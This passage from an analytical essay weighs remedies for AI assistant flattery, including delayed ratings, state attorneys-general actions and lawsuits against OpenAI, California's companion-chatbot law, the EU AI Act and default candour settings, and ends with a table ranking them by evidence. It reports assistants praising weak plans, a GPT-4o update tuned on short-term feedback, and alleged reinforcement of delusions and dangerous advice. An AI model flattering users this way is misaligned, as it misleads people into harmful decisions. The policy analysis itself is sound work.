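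Good advice can also have no visible result. If the frank answer had persuaded people to give up the idea, most would never have learnt what they avoided, and some would still resent the assistant after a month. For other questions, a month is far too short. Nobody can rate a promise about the afterlife after learning whether it was true, so churches offer no record of this remedy.

The case for delayed ratings rests mostly on theory. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, newspapers slant their reports less when readers soon learn the truth. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the GPT-4o update, which also supports delaying ratings. Delay should help most with questions that have a clear result within weeks, such as whether a job application succeeded, but theories of motivated belief predict the strongest drift on other questions.

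### What the law reaches

Social media offers a closer precedent for legal remedies than religion does, because American courts do not rule on whether a religious doctrine is true. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the states are following a consumer-protection strategy that won $942 million from Meta. The award shows that such suits can cost a company a lot of money, but it does not show that they improve the product.

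The most direct official challenge to AI flattery is a letter that 42 attorneys general of American states and territories sent to 13 companies in December 2025. According to Inside Investigator, the letter's definition of sycophantic output includes "overly flattering or agreeable responses", validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. That definition would clearly cover praise for a weak business plan. Much of its wording matches OpenAI's description of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

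The attorneys general argued that existing law already applies. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) summarises their position that sycophantic outputs are "dark patterns", or designs that steer people into choices against their own interests, and that states already require companies to warn users of risks and not to market defective products. The attorneys general also wanted companies to separate decisions about revenue from decisions about model safety, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. Storyboard18 reports that they wanted outside auditors to test models before release and publish the findings without the company's approval.

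The attorneys general asked for commitments by January 16, 2026 (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, 2025), but their letter has no legal force. Its main effect may have been to prepare for lawsuits. Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, including five that had signed the letter.

Eight states suing OpenAI argue that it made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Their suits rest on state consumer protection laws (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many rival products lack. Florida had already sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, and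 there are dozens of private suits. California sued in November, calling OpenAI a public nuisance and accusing it of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

At the start of December 2026, the October suits were only seven weeks old, so it was too early to know how courts would rule on them. The states could win without establishing anything about ordinary flattery. Agreeableness is part of their case, but the harms they describe are self-harm, violence and bad medical advice, and much of the legal claim concerns what OpenAI told the public about safety. A company could respond by handling crises better, protecting teenagers and advertising more cautiously, while its assistant kept flattering users in ordinary conversations.

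Ordinary flattery is hard to take to court. Suppose it costs a million people $100 each in poor decisions. The total harm is $100 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $100, and anyone who did sue would struggle to prove that the assistant's praise caused their loss. A state can sue on behalf of everyone at once, which makes the small losses worth pursuing, but it would still struggle to prove that the praise caused them.

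California also has a law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human, and must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. They must give users they know are minors further protections, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. But the law as passed does not require accuracy or frankness, so an operator can comply even if its companion agrees with everything a user says.

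The European Union's AI Act comes closer in principle. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

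The word "purposefully" makes the ban harder to apply, because an assistant can learn flattery from ratings even if nobody at the company wanted it. A regulator might reply that the flattery becomes deliberate once the company knows about it and leaves it in place. The man would also have to suffer, or be likely to suffer, significant harm. Losing his savings might qualify, but false praise for a poem would not. The ban is therefore more likely to cover a chatbot that exploits a dependent user than one that tells everybody their ideas are promising.

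### Settings for candour

Letting each person choose how frank an assistant should be requires no regulator and respects different tastes. This setting can make a real difference to people who use it, judging by how much better Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant kept to its correct answers under pressure.

But the people most at risk may be the least likely to turn on the candid setting. Noshin and colleagues found that isolated people and those dealing with trauma were especially likely to seek affirmation. Suppose a fifth of users would act on bad advice if an assistant endorsed it. If one in ten of them chose the candid setting, along with half of all other users, the company could truthfully report that 42 percent of its users had chosen it, even though 90 percent of those who needed it had not.

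Making candour the default should reach more users, because many people never change a default. Those who want reassurance could still switch, but they would know they had asked for it. User satisfaction would probably fall, and any rival with a more flattering default would gain. This is an argument for an industry-wide default, which companies are unlikely to adopt without pressure from a regulator.

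Delaying changes to an assistant's candour setting would help people who want frankness in general but not at the moment they receive it, as fixed sermons helped the churchgoer who wanted to stay sober. A user who chose candour could have the assistant wait a day before accepting any change, so that he could not switch it off in the middle of an unwelcome answer. The comparison with sermons is only an analogy, and the delay would not help anyone who never chose candour.

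### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that each would reduce flattery where people used it, not by how many people it would reach.

| Remedy | Evidence from AI | Evidence by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candid setting, preferably the default | Accuracy-first instructions made a model hold correct answers under pressure | Fixed sermons that a listener cannot soften |
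| 2. Independent tests and publicity | Audits found broken rules, and public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw an update | Patients with medical knowledge had fewer operations |
| 3. Published rules | A rule without a test failed in April 2025, and a later model that OpenAI tested for sycophancy flattered less | Creeds that survived while preaching changed |
| 4. Delayed ratings | OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for its flattering update | A model of newspapers whose readers soon learn the truth |
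| 5. Lawsuits and statutes | Many claims, but no sign yet of an effect on ordinary flattery | A large award against Meta |
| 6. Income that does not depend on users | None | Salaried clergy, with mixed results |
| 7. Boards that shareholders do not control | A nonprofit board did not prevent the April 2025 update | Bishops, with no clear effect on strictness |

The candid setting ranks first because researchers have tested it directly, although only on one small model with a simulated user. Only part of the second entry concerns ordinary flattery, and the ridicule was effective against a sudden change. The order of the last four is much less certain. Lawsuits would rank much higher if even one court ruled that everyday flattery was a deceptive practice.

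The income remedy ranks low because nobody has tried it on a leading assistant, not because there is evidence against it. A fair trial would start two groups of users on the same model and have a separate team update each group's version for a year. One team's budget would depend on how many users stayed, and the other's would be fixed. If only the first team's assistant became more flattering, the result would be the first direct evidence from AI for Hume's argument.
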